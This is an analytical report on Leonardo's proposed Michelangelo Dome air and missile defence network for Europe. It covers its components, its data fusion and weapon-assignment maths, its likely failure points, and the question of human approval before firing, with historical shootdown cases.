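# Leonardo's Michelangelo Dome: design, automation and progress of an Italian air defence network

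## What Leonardo proposed and why Europe wants such a system

Michelangelo Dome is an air and missile defence architecture that the Italian company Leonardo presented in Rome on 27 November 2025. Leonardo intends it to connect radars, satellites, guns and missiles from different makers and countries, and to use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine their data and propose or assign a response to each threat. It is not a new missile or radar. The company's launch release, *Cingolani presents "Michelangelo - The Security Dome"* (2025), calls it "not a standalone system, but a comprehensive architecture". Osborne's *Leonardo Outlines 'Michelangelo Dome' Vision For European Air Defense* more cautiously describes a proposal to develop such an architecture.

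Roberto Cingolani, then Leonardo's chief executive, presented the project. In the preceding days he had shown it to the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, the chief of the defence staff, General Luciano Portolano, and the heads of the armed services, according to Peruzzi in *Leonardo unveils “Michelangelo Dome”*. Cingolani said that a joint team of company staff and military officers would design the system, and that without the armed forces it would remain a "wishful technological exercise". The system is meant to counter aircraft, missiles, drones, hostile ground forces, and attacks on and under the sea, although Mottola (2025), in *Leonardo unveils MICHELANGELO DOME, its new integrated defence system*, noted that air and missile defence remains central.

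Leonardo proposed an architecture rather than a weapon because Cingolani believes Europe's armed forces lack connections between their land, sea and air platforms, which older doctrines kept apart. "The hardware is pretty much okay," he told the audience, according to the UK Defence Journal. Leonardo's plug-in module, MC5, would link existing command systems.

Leonardo is a state-controlled company, and the Italian government chooses its chief executive for three-year terms. In spring 2026 the government replaced Cingolani with Lorenzo Mariani. At his farewell press conference, Cingolani defended state control, saying that a defence firm that pursued only profit "could decide to sell assets to an enemy country" (Kington, *Outgoing Leonardo boss touts ‘Michelangelo Dome,’ cyber tack as key achievements*, 2026). In *Michelangelo Security Dome development marks first achievement with successful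 air defence test* (2025), the company reported 2024 revenue of 17.8 billion euros and factories in Italy, the United Kingdom, Poland and the United States. It also owns 25% of MBDA, a European missile maker whose other owners are Airbus and BAE Systems. MBDA makes the Aster missile, which the Franco-Italian SAMP/T air defence system fires. Leonardo thus has an interest both in the layer that would connect Europe's weapons and in some of the weapons. It offers customers either the module alone or a package with missiles (Breaking Defense, *Leonardo to launch Michelangelo air defense dome test in Ukraine*, 2026).

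### How layered air defence works

An air defence engagement follows a fixed sequence called the kill chain. A sensor, usually a radar, detects an object. Repeated measurements turn the detection into a track, an estimate of where the object is and where it is heading. An operator or a computer then identifies the object as friendly, civilian or hostile. A commander decides whether to engage it and with what, and a weapon intercepts it. Anything that stops a threat is called an effector, whether it is an interceptor missile, a gun or a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link. Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and computers that turn sensor data into orders. Integrated air and missile defence (IAMD) links sensors, command posts and effectors so that they work as one defence against aircraft, drones and missiles. Without these links, two batteries may fire at the same target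 while another gets through.

No single weapon suits every target. Attack drones are slow, low and cheap. Cruise missiles fly like small pilotless aircraft, often close to the ground, while ballistic missiles climb high and fall at several times the speed of sound. France's Académie de l'air et de l'espace recommends different defences against each in *Vers un indispensable bouclier aérien européen* (2026). It wants thousands of inexpensive interceptor drones to stop attack drones. It prefers fighter aircraft and MBDA's VL MICA, a ground-launched missile that it rates among the best value for money, against cruise missiles. It would reserve SAMP/T and the American Patriot for ballistic missiles because both are too expensive to use on other targets.

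Layers also give the defender a second chance. If an outer layer stops 80% of incoming objects and an inner layer stops 80% of the rest, only 4% get through. This calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, which isn't true if an attacker sends enough objects to exhaust both at once.

### Mass attacks, short warnings and the price of a shot

Russia has attacked Ukraine in roughly this way. According to the Academy, Russia launches up to 1,000 drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles on the heaviest nights, and Ukraine shoots down 80 to 90% of them. On a night with 1,000 launches, 100 to 200 still get through, and the Academy says they cause considerable damage to infrastructure and many civilian casualties. Peruzzi also cites the exchanges between Israel and Iran and the attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, in which ballistic missiles, one-way drones and rockets came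 from almost every direction.

Distance gave defenders in the Middle East some time to coordinate, but Europe would have less. Cingolani said that Rome "can be hit in a few hundred seconds", and spoke of hypersonic weapons (those faster than five times the speed of sound) covering five or six kilometres per second. At that speed, a weapon would travel 2,000 kilometres in about six minutes, so his figure is plausible for the fastest weapons. It does not apply to the drones that make up most of the weapons flown over Ukraine, which need hours for a long flight.

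Drones are expensive to shoot down, and they come in large numbers. Lockheed Martin has designed a cheaper Patriot missile at around 2 million dollars, less than half the price of the current PAC-3 MSE, according to Axios' *What we know about Lockheed's new Patriot missile* (2026). Most estimates put the price of a one-way attack drone in the tens of thousands of dollars, so a defender who fires a PAC-3 MSE at one may spend a hundred times what the attacker spent. Admiral Vandier of NATO now speaks of a "price war", according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO scrambles to adapt after Ukraine reshapes drone warfare strategy* (2026). Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in Politico's *5 ways the Iran war shows NATO is not ready to fight* (2026) that Russia makes 6,000 to 7,000 attack drones a month and that NATO allies would run out of their high-value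 interceptors within weeks.

A network could help with some of this by passing on warnings sooner and saving expensive missiles for the targets that need them. But linking launchers does not add missiles to them, and cheap effectors do not remove the need for expensive ones. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told Axios that offering a drone interceptor in place of a PAC-3 is a "non sequitur". A network also does not address the price of European equipment. The Academy found that a drone-jamming gun costs 25,000 euros in France and 1,200 in Ukraine.

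### Europe's overlapping programmes

European states bought their air defences separately. ItaMilRadar's *Michelangelo Dome* (2025) describes the result as a patchwork of national systems, many of which cannot communicate with each other. But NATO has long run an integrated air defence, and its Air Command and Control System already has national branches; the Academy advises Europeans to build on it. Leonardo likewise places Michelangelo on top of NATO's command structure and promises compliance with NATO standards. The Academy's timetable is less encouraging for a project this ambitious. It lists a first level of common command, built on NATO's existing work, among the things Europe can have quickly, but puts a fully interconnected organisation with heavy use of AI in its slowest category.

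The largest European effort so far, the German-led European Sky Shield Initiative, coordinates national purchases of existing systems, among them the German IRIS-T, Patriot and the Israeli Arrow 3. Shephard Media's *NATO members and Finland to embark on European Sky Shield Initiative* reported that ministers from 14 NATO allies and Finland signed a letter of intent for it in October 2022. It had 24 members by April 2026, according to Shaikh (2026). In *How NATO's Air Defense Future Is Unfolding*, Shaikh judged that European-led procurement had advanced further than either a NATO-led approach or the existing loose federation of national defences.

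Italy and France stayed outside Sky Shield. France objected to its reliance on American and Israeli weapons, and it does not include SAMP/T (*Steps Taken Towards a European Sky Shield*, Modern Diplomacy, 2025). The two countries have instead promoted SAMP/T on their own, and in September 2025 Denmark, a Sky Shield member, chose it over Patriot. When Leonardo launched Michelangelo, it was unclear whether the company's technology would become part of Sky Shield (Davies, *Italy's Leonardo unveils AI-powered 'Michelangelo Dome' to boost Europe's defence*, 2025). Cingolani presented Michelangelo as a help to the common effort and said, "It's not replacing anything."

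The European Commission's defence roadmap of October 2025 named a European Air Shield and a European Drone Defence Initiative among its flagship projects. The drone initiative grew out of proposals for a "drone wall" along the EU's eastern border. Funding comes mainly through Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a 150-billion-euro loan programme that the EU adopted in May 2025 to encourage joint procurement of European-made equipment. Analisi Difesa's *Leonardo* (2026) summarises a September 2026 interview in which Mariani said that "a certain fragmentation" persisted in European defence and that common programmes, supported by SAFE, should overcome it.

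Governments started more initiatives in 2026. In February Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland launched LEAP, a programme for low-cost effectors and autonomous drones (AFP, *Europe's top military powers launch 'low-cost' air defence*, 2026). In July nine European countries, including Italy, France and Germany, joined Ukraine in founding the Anti-Ballistic Missile Coalition. Its members promised common requirements, technical working groups and a roadmap in its declaration (Anti-Ballistic Missile Coalition, 2026). The coalition's flagship project is Freyja, a system that the Ukrainian company Fire Point is developing around its own interceptor. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy wanted it in operation within 12 months, according to Breaking Defense's *Nine European allies join Ukraine in new anti-ballistic coalition* (2026). In late November France opened a separate pact with its defence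 industry on counter-drone equipment, which its forces urgently need (Ruitenberg, *France kicks off defense-industry pact to build up counter-drone efforts*, 2026).

### SkyDefender and the other domes

Michelangelo's closest counterpart is SkyDefender, a three-layer integrated defence system that the French electronics company Thales launched in March 2026. ForceShield covers drones and other threats at short range. SAMP/T NG, the new version of the Franco-Italian system, engages targets up to 150 kilometres away. For long-range warning, Thales offers radars that it says can detect targets up to 5,000 kilometres away, and infrared satellites that would detect a launch before any ground radar could. A command system called SkyView manages all three layers. Like Leonardo, Thales promises an open architecture, AI and compatibility with other makers' equipment.

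The two companies differ most in what they say is ready. Leonardo described an architecture that it would build in stages with the Italian forces, with a first version due at the end of 2027. Thales called SkyDefender "combat-proven" and "available today". That claim is easier to defend for components, such as the earlier SAMP/T that Ukraine has used, than for the combined system, which Thales had only just announced.

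The rivals' systems overlap in ownership and equipment. Thales and MBDA jointly own Eurosam, the lead contractor for SAMP/T NG, so Leonardo has an indirect stake, through MBDA, in the middle layer of SkyDefender. Leonardo also holds 33% of Thales Alenia Space, which offers the warning satellites. Both companies offer SAMP/T NG, Thales with its Ground Fire radar and Leonardo with a Kronos radar. They therefore compete mainly over the command layer at the top.

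Comparisons with better-known systems can mislead. The news report *Italian aerospace group Leonardo unveils ‘Michelangelo Dome’ air defense system* likened the project to Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011. Iron Dome is a complete weapon with its own radar, control post and interceptors, used mainly against short-range rockets. Patriot is also complete in this sense, but it reaches further and can stop ballistic missiles. Michelangelo would instead coordinate batteries of this kind. The American Golden Dome, by contrast, is a broad programme with many sub-programmes and a large space component, as Decode39's *Leonardo unveils “Michelangelo Dome”* explained.

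### Who gains from a shared dome, and whether several domes can be one

Cingolani's political argument was that countries that cannot buy the best equipment could still take part. He gave the example of an eastern European state without the money for Patriot or the F-35 fighter: "if they have a missile somewhere, we can integrate it". The state would contribute what it has, and the separate national "bubbles" would grow into one large dome. ItaMilRadar agreed that smaller states could gain awareness and reach without massive investment.

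The gain would be uneven. A poorer country could receive tracks from its neighbours' radars and satellites, and so fire its own missiles earlier and with better data. Those missiles would still be unable to stop a ballistic warhead, so the country would depend on a neighbour having a battery within range and interceptors to spare. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, the countries nearest to Russia, are also absent from the July coalition, as an Al Jazeera article in the Dominican Republic Post's *Russia-Ukraine war* (2026) noted.

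A more awkward objection is that Michelangelo may add to the fragmentation it is meant to cure. Wall, in *Missile Defense Riches Drive Dome Dreams*, called domes the defence industry's latest gold rush. Besides Leonardo and Thales, Airbus and the German missile maker Diehl are working on integrated air and missile defence, and agreed in June to deepen their cooperation (Airbus, 2026). Governments have also multiplied frameworks. The specialist site Norsk Luftvern, in *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Coalition* (2026), counted three that touch ballistic missile defence: Sky Shield, the EU's defence industry programme and the July coalition. It noted that the coalition's declaration obliges no member to buy anything. Cingolani said Michelangelo began because European programmes had stalled, "so we decided to do something at national level" and offer it to Europe afterwards. French and German companies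 could use the same reasoning to justify domes of their own.

Leonardo replies that open systems can merge. Cingolani said in March 2026 that he was willing to work with Thales and dreamed of "a total dome" over the whole continent, and in July both companies attended the coalition's first meeting. Common standards for connecting radars and launchers do make merging easier, but they don't settle which company's software will coordinate the combined system, and each company would like it to be its own. Governments have a similar problem with control, since countries that agree on a data format may still disagree about whether one of them may commit another's last interceptors. ItaMilRadar warned that states may refuse to give up even part of their command over air defence. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Managing the Skies* found that proposals for a shared air shield return after every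 major Russian incursion, then fail over concerns about escalation, legal authority and alliance cohesion.

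## How the system is meant to track threats and assign weapons

Most of the radars and weapons in Leonardo's plan already exist or have their own development programmes. The new element is MC5, the module that would connect them. Defence24's *Italy’s Leonardo sets up Ukraine subsidiary and prepares Michelangelo Dome component*, written after the company's July 2026 results, describes MC5 as still in design. Yet in March, Leonardo claimed "full capability" against everything from hypersonic missiles to large drone swarms in its *Update to the business plan, including objectives and priorities* (2026). Some of the separate weapons can stop some of these threats, but the network cannot yet have full capability because its central module is unfinished.

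### Sensors and weapons by layer

| Layer | Part | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Space | OPSAT 3000 and COSMO-SkyMed imaging satellites | In service |
| Space | Space Guardian, 20 imaging satellites | In development |
| Space | Defence ministry satellites with infrared and radar sensors | In development (funded) |
| Space | Satellites for tracking and for relaying data | Only planned |
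| Long range | L-band ground radars | In development, on order |
| Middle | Kronos Grand Mobile High Power radar with SAMP/T NG | In qualification |
| Middle | Aster missile family | In service |
| Dead zone | Guns of 30 to 76 mm, such as the Hystrix 76 | On offer, derived from naval turrets |
| All | MC5 | In development |

The satellites now in service take pictures of the ground, OPSAT 3000 with an optical camera and COSMO-SkyMed with radar. They can show that launchers have moved but cannot follow a missile in flight. A satellite 500 kilometres up stays above the horizon of any one place for about twelve minutes at most, and its camera covers only a strip of the ground below. Payload's *Leonardo’s Missile-Defense Demo in Ukraine Aims To Be a Blueprint* lists imaging radar, very sharp optical cameras, computers and optical data links for Space Guardian, which it calls the dome's eyes,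 but no infrared sensor to spot a launch. Infrared sensors will fly on the defence ministry's satellites, about which Peruzzi found no further details. The satellites meant for tracking, in orbits of 550 to 1,200 kilometres, were still "under definition". Until they exist, the first warning of a launch would have to come from a ground radar or an ally's satellites.

The main ground radar for this job is the GBR (Ground-Based Radar), a large fixed L-band model. L-band waves are fairly long for radar and suit long-range searches. Leonardo expects the GBR to detect ballistic and hypersonic threats more than 2,000 kilometres away. This range applies only to objects at high altitude, because the Earth's curve hides lower ones. At 2,000 kilometres, a target must be roughly 300 kilometres up to be in a ground radar's line of sight. A radar on a 20-metre mast can't detect a drone flying at 100 metres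 until the drone is within about 60 kilometres, however powerful the radar is.

A second figure, 3,000 kilometres, is often quoted for these radars. When Leonardo announced an order for four of them, a mix of GBRs and a mobile type called MLRR, it described them as "designed to counter long range ballistic threats (3,000 km)". The figure most naturally refers to the missiles' range. Defensemirror's *Leonardo to Build Long-range Missile Defence Radars for Italy* (2025) instead reported it as the radars' detection range, which Leonardo's wording does not support.

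In the middle layer, the Kronos Grand Mobile High Power radar works in C-band, whose shorter waves give a more precise position. It steers its beam electronically, so one antenna can search, track and guide a missile almost at the same time. It handled both tracking and missile guidance in a qualification launch in December 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *Fourth Kronos GM HP radar passes factory acceptance tests* reports that the fourth radar built for Italy's SAMP/T NG batteries has passed those tests. The Aster missile that SAMP/T NG fires follows position updates from the ground for most of its flight, then homes in with a small radar in its nose. Italian warships fire missiles of the same family, using a radar that combines X- and C-band. Leonardo is also developing an S-band radar for the navy's next destroyers.

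In the dead zone, the system relies on cheaper shots. Fiorenza, in *Special Report*, describes the Hystrix 76 as a trailer-mounted, remotely operated turret with a 76 mm gun and a range of over 7 kilometres, depending on the ammunition and the target. It can fire DART, a guided shell for hitting manoeuvring missiles and fixed-wing drones. The gun fires 76 rounds a minute and holds 76 ready rounds, enough for one minute of continuous fire. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cross 7 kilometres in 28 seconds, enough time for about 35 rounds. An attack drone at 50 metres per second would take 140 seconds, and the gun could use up its ready rounds before a group of them had passed. Since the zone is 10 to 15 kilometres deep, covering it takes several guns.

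### From detections to one track

If an enemy fires a ballistic missile at an Italian city, the GBR detects it first and starts a track. It then cues a Kronos radar by passing on where to look, so the Kronos finds the missile without searching the whole sky. Leonardo has publicly described the process up to this point.

When two radars report what may be the same object, data fusion software must determine whether it is and then combine the reports. The usual method weights each measurement by its precision. If the radars have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average has a variance of 1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). With errors of 100 and 50 metres, the combined error is about 45 metres, only slightly better than the more precise radar alone. A second sensor helps more when it views the target from another angle or when the first one loses it.

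Matching reports of the same object is harder than averaging them. If the software treats one missile as two, the defence may waste an interceptor on an object that does not exist. If it merges two missiles into one track, the second gets through without anyone firing at it. These errors become more likely when many drones fly close together, which is the kind of attack Leonardo designed the dome for. Leonardo promises "advanced data fusion from multiple sensors" but has not given a rate for either error or specified whether the radars would share finished tracks or raw detections. Sharing raw detections lets the network track an object that each radar detects only now and then, but it requires faster links and closely synchronised clocks.

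### Assessing the threat

The next task is to work out what the object is, where it is heading and how much damage it could do. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, gravity largely determines its path, so a computer can estimate where and when it will hit. A drone can change course at any moment, so its target is harder to predict from its heading.

Leonardo says that predictive algorithms will let the dome "anticipate hostile activity". This could mean projecting a track forward, which air defence computers have done for decades, or forecasting an attack before the launch from satellite pictures and other intelligence, which is much harder to get right. The company has published no accuracy figures for either. Larizza, in *Leonardo helps companies expand business with advanced data analysis*, gives the longest list of the AI involved, but does not match any technique to a task: predictive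 algorithms, neural networks, generative AI and the company's own large language models. A language model might usefully summarise intelligence reports for an officer, but it would be an odd choice for tracking a missile, which requires an exact and repeatable answer within a fraction of a second.

Leonardo's *C4ISTAR SYSTEMS HR* describes command systems that already assess threats and assign weapons. Michelangelo would coordinate both tasks across ships, ground batteries and aircraft, which now mostly handle them separately.

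### MC5 and the kill web

In Leonardo's design, each ship, missile battery or air operations centre would keep its own command system and receive an MC5 module. The module would communicate over the standard military data links already in use, and would add faster links and types of data that the existing ones do not carry. According to Peruzzi, MC5 repeats the same cycle throughout an attack. It collects the engagement plans of all the platforms, checks them against the current picture of the attack, calculates the best joint plan and distributes orders. If a battery fails or a drone changes course, the next cycle produces a new plan. This cycle could run with or without a requirement that an operator approve an order before a weapon fires.

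In a traditional kill chain, a battery fires at what its own radar tracks. Shephard Media's *Leonardo unveils plans for Michelangelo air defence dome* quoted Cingolani as wanting to move from such chains "to a single dome, which becomes a web". Leonardo describes this kill web as "one sensor, best or any shooter". If any radar can serve any launcher, five radars and five launchers can be paired in 25 ways instead of five. For example, a battery behind a mountain could use a track from a ship to launch at a missile before its own radar could detect it.

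Not every sensor can support every launcher, though. The launcher has to be within range, and the borrowed track has to be precise enough to bring the missile to where its own seeker can find the target. Some pairings will be useful only for early warning. Peruzzi says the armed forces' doctrines will also determine which connections the network may use, so it may have far fewer working pairs than the hardware would allow.

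Leonardo calls the architecture distributed but has not explained where the joint plan is calculated. If one computer calculated it for every module, an attacker who disabled that computer would disable the coordination. Each module could instead calculate its own copy, so that coordination would survive the loss of a node, but two modules with slightly different tracks might reach different plans and send two interceptors after one target. Engineers have ways to handle both problems, though these add delay or complexity, and the choice of design would greatly affect how the system behaves under attack.

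### "Hundreds of terabytes per second"

Cingolani said at the launch that the system could analyse hundreds of terabytes of sensor data per second. This is the most specific performance figure for Michelangelo's computing, but it cannot be the rate at which data travels between the modules, because tracks are small. If the network followed 10,000 objects and sent 1,000 bytes about each every second, it would carry 10 megabytes per second, a ten-millionth of 100 terabytes.

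The figure of 100 terabytes per second makes more sense as a total of raw signals inside the sensors, before any processing. As a rough illustration, a digital radar with 1,000 receiving channels, each producing 400 megabytes per second, would generate 0.4 terabytes per second. It would still take 250 such radars to reach 100 terabytes per second, and Italy has ordered four of the new long-range ones.

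Processing so much data centrally is also implausible. Davinci-2, Leonardo's planned successor to its current supercomputer in Genoa, will have 30 petabytes of memory, according to Larizza. At 100 terabytes per second, that would fill up in five minutes. Simone Ungaro, Leonardo's co-general manager for strategy and innovation, told Larizza that the company is putting computing power into sensors, ships, aircraft and satellites as well as data centres. Each radar then reduces its own signals to a few tracks and sends only those. This is a sensible design, but it means that the terabyte figure measures how much data the sensors discard, not how good the resulting decisions are.

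### The arithmetic of assignment

Choosing which weapon should engage which threat is a well-known mathematical problem, weapon-target assignment, which researchers have studied since the 1950s. Mottola lists it among the system's functions. Leonardo has not published MC5's algorithm, so the standard formula shows what kind of problem the module must solve, and not how it does so:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

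Vᵢ is the value of threat i, the damage expected if it gets through. The chance that one shot from weapon j destroys threat i is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is the number of shots that weapon j fires at it. Each bracket gives the chance that the threat survives one shot. Multiplying the brackets gives its chance of surviving every shot, if the shots succeed or fail independently. The sum over all threats is the expected loss. Weapon j has only mⱼ shots, so Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ mⱼ.

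In an invented example, an interceptor and a gun have one shot each against two threats, a ballistic missile with a value of 10 and a drone with a value of 2. The interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying the missile and a 0.9 chance of destroying the drone. The gun cannot destroy the missile but has a 0.7 chance of destroying the drone.

| What happens | Loss from missile | Loss from drone | Expected loss |
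|---|---|---|---|
| Both weapons fire at the drone | 10 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 10.06 |
| Interceptor at missile, gun at drone | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2.6 |
| The same plan with the labels swapped | 10 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 10.2 |

Without coordination, each crew might reasonably choose the drone, because its own weapon works best against it, and leave the missile alone. The coordinated plan cuts the expected loss by about three quarters. But if the network confuses the two targets, it sends the interceptor after the drone and the gun after the missile, which the gun cannot hit. The result is slightly worse than no coordination. Coordination helps only when identification is right, and a shared picture makes this more important because every battery on the network acts on the same wrong label. If the labels are swapped even one time in ten, the expected loss of the coordinated plan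 rises from 2.6 to 3.36.

Real attacks are much larger. Twenty weapons with one shot each can be assigned to fifty threats in about 10³⁴ ways. Software cannot check every plan, and no known method solves all large cases quickly, so practical systems often use a good plan they can find in time. According to Peruzzi, MC5 calculates "the global optimal solution", though a plan within a few per cent of the optimum would work just as well because the inputs are less accurate than that. Estimates of the chance of a kill come from tests and simulations that may not match the enemy's latest missile, and someone has to decide in advance how much a power station is worth compared with an air base.

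The formula covers only a single moment, so it will assign the last interceptor now even if a second wave is ten minutes behind. More elaborate versions assign a value to saving ammunition for later, but they need a forecast of what the enemy will send. The formula also assumes that every object on the list is hostile, so firing at an airliner by mistake would count as a success.

### Where the network could fail

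Delay affects fast targets most. If a radar report takes one second to arrive, a missile travelling at 4 kilometres per second has moved 4 kilometres in that time. Software can correct for this as long as the missile keeps to a predictable path. If the missile turns at 10 g, it can be about 440 metres from its predicted position after three seconds. Each extra link between a distant radar and a launcher adds some delay. Leonardo promises "low-latency" decisions but gives no figure.

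An attacker can jam the radars, which shortens their detection range, or jam the radio links between the batteries. Jamming the links could disable the network even if every battery still works. Each crew would then have to fight alone with its own radar, as it does today, and should practise doing so. Leonardo has not described how MC5 would hand control back to the local systems, or how it would merge their different pictures of the airspace when the links return.

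Cyberattack is a greater danger to a connected defence than to separate ones. If Leonardo installs the same module in every command system, a single flaw could expose them all. Without shutting anything down, an intruder could create false tracks that draw interceptors away from real missiles, or change a label and produce the result in the third row of the table above. Leonardo describes the links as cyber-resilient and secure by design, aims that any supplier would state, but it has released no results from an independent attempt to break in.

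Old equipment also poses a difficulty. Ukraine, where Leonardo plans its first trial, combines Soviet-designed systems with Western missiles and locally built sensors, as Defence24 points out. A plug-in can translate an old radar's messages into a common format, but it cannot improve the radar's measurements. A radar with an angular error of half a degree misplaces a target 100 kilometres away by almost 900 metres, which is accurate enough to warn another battery but often not to guide its missile. Old data links are also slow. Link 16, the standard NATO link, typically refreshes a surveillance track about every 12 seconds, during which a cruise missile flies about 3 kilometres.

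Allies may also withhold data that the formula requires, because armed forces closely guard each weapon's kill probability and remaining ammunition. A country might share tracks but refuse to reveal that its battery is down to four missiles, or that its interceptor performs badly against a certain type of warhead. MC5 would then have to rely on guesses and could assign a target to a battery that cannot stop it.

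Finally, the defenders may run out of interceptors. Cingolani acknowledged the problem in March 2026, according to Startmag's *All the new plans of Leonardo*. He put the precision of air defence shields at 94 to 96% but said that when an enemy launches hundreds or thousands of missiles and drones, "some always get through". At that rate, 40 to 60 out of 1,000 would. He gave no source for the percentages, which are well above the 80 to 90% that Ukraine achieves on its heaviest nights, and they apply only while the defenders still have something to fire. Once the interceptors are gone, none of the remaining weapons can destroy a ballistic missile, so no assignment plan can reduce the loss.

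## Who decides to fire

MC5 could send its orders with or without a person approving each shot. Neither Leonardo nor the Italian defence ministry appears to have said publicly which arrangement Michelangelo will use. Leonardo promises that the system will "automatically coordinate the most suitable effectors", which could mean that a computer picks a battery and then either fires it or waits for an officer's consent.

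Reports from the launch leave unclear whether a person or the system decides to fire. Mottola describes a system that supports commanders' decisions but also evaluates threats and assigns weapons. Peruzzi quotes Cingolani as saying that the architecture should "provide more time for decision making", which suggests that people still decide. Because military doctrine will shape the network's configuration, each customer may be able to choose the approval rule, as with Patriot, which has automatic and semi-automatic modes. Italy and a foreign buyer could then run the same software under different rules, and either could change its rule during an attack.

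Two remarks by Leonardo's chief executives touch on who decides to fire, but neither settles it. Cingolani was explaining why Amazon or Google should not manage the data when he said that Europe's AI "has to be supervised by our own person" (UK Defence Journal's *Leonardo shows Michelangelo an AI missile shield for Europe*). Mariani said in September 2026 that Leonardo had networked guns of three calibres under a command system, "selecting the right weapon and time" (Analisi Difesa's *Mariani* (2026)), but he did not say whether a gunner confirms the choice.

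### Degrees of human control

The possible arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the system fires. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself unless the person watching stops it. In a fully automatic mode, the system fires and nobody can intervene.

Some weapons have been able to fire automatically for decades. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered service in 1980, can search for, track and shoot at incoming missiles without further orders once the crew has switched it to automatic. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett locked on to a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radars. Some of its rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri, which had released the chaff, but nobody was killed.

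A supervisor can stop such a gun only if there is enough time. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 2 kilometres in under 7 seconds, so a person who needs 5 seconds to understand the display has less than 2 seconds left to intervene. The crew's main decisions are therefore when to switch the gun to automatic and in which direction to let it fire.

Michelangelo could also use several modes at once. Commanders might let it jam drones automatically, fire guns under supervision and launch an Aster only with an officer's approval. So a general promise to keep "a human in the loop" would reveal little unless Leonardo or the ministry specified which weapons and targets it covered.

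### How many seconds a person gets

An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cross 10 kilometres, roughly the depth of the dead zone. If 50 drones arrive together and one operator must approve each engagement, the operator has 4 seconds per drone. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Time available | Time per drone |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, 10 km | 200 s | 4 s |
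| One operator, only the 7 km that a 76 mm gun covers | 140 s | 2.8 s |
| Four operators, 10 km | 200 s | 16 s |
| One operator, drones tracked from 60 km and approved before they reach 10 km | 1,000 s | 20 s |

A shared network of sensors could track the drones earlier, giving the operator five times as long as in the first case. Michelangelo might therefore make human approval easier, as Cingolani's remark about time suggests. The operator could also approve drones in groups, since fifty objects flying in formation from a hostile border don't require fifty separate judgements. However, a group approval is only as reliable as the software that sorts the objects into groups.

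A ballistic missile averaging 3 kilometres per second covers 2,000 kilometres in about 11 minutes. Suppose the radar needs the first 2 minutes to detect the missile and predict its target, and the interceptor flies for 1 minute to meet it 60 kilometres from that target, 20 seconds before impact. Commanders then have just under 8 minutes to decide. If the radar first detects the missile only 300 kilometres away, they have about 20 seconds for both tracking and the decision.

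Cingolani based his case on the faster end of the range. With 180 seconds and seven people around a table, he said, a decision "may work for one missile but not for twenty". At the speeds he cited, the assumptions above also give about three minutes. But if twenty missiles came from one launch area, the seven people could decide once that the salvo is hostile and let the computer pair interceptors with missiles, a calculation that people do badly under pressure. Governments will want to keep the judgement that their country is under attack.

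### What went wrong in earlier shootdowns

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. Supporters of automation can fairly cite the case, since the computer had better information than the crew. Critics of the ship's design answer that its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out from changing numbers.

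During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery did not receive the aircraft's identification signal. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have corrected its classification. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" against what appeared to be a ballistic missile. The system fired, although the officer had not meant to order a launch.

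The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) explained that even a reliable system could produce such errors because so many friendly aircraft passed so many radars. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so a very small error rate was enough to kill someone. Italy would face the same problem in peacetime. Its controllers handle roughly two million flights a year. Software that mistook one in 100,000 of them for a threat would raise about 20 false alarms annually, and a person with time to check could dismiss nearly all of them.

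On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, and all 176 people on board died. Iran was expecting American retaliation for its missile attack on bases in Iraq. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The departing airliner therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The rules required human approval from the command centre, but the radio link failed and the operator fired without it. A working network might have prevented the disaster by comparing the unit's track with another radar's, but it might also have sent the misplaced track to other batteries.

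More recent cases show that better networks have not removed the danger. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had been defending its group against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier and fired at a second. Both crew members of the downed aircraft ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, criticised the ship's poor situational awareness and the lack of joint training with the carrier group. Three days after the shooting, an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near it during a Ukrainian drone attack, and cited technical failures.

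### Does the operator still decide?

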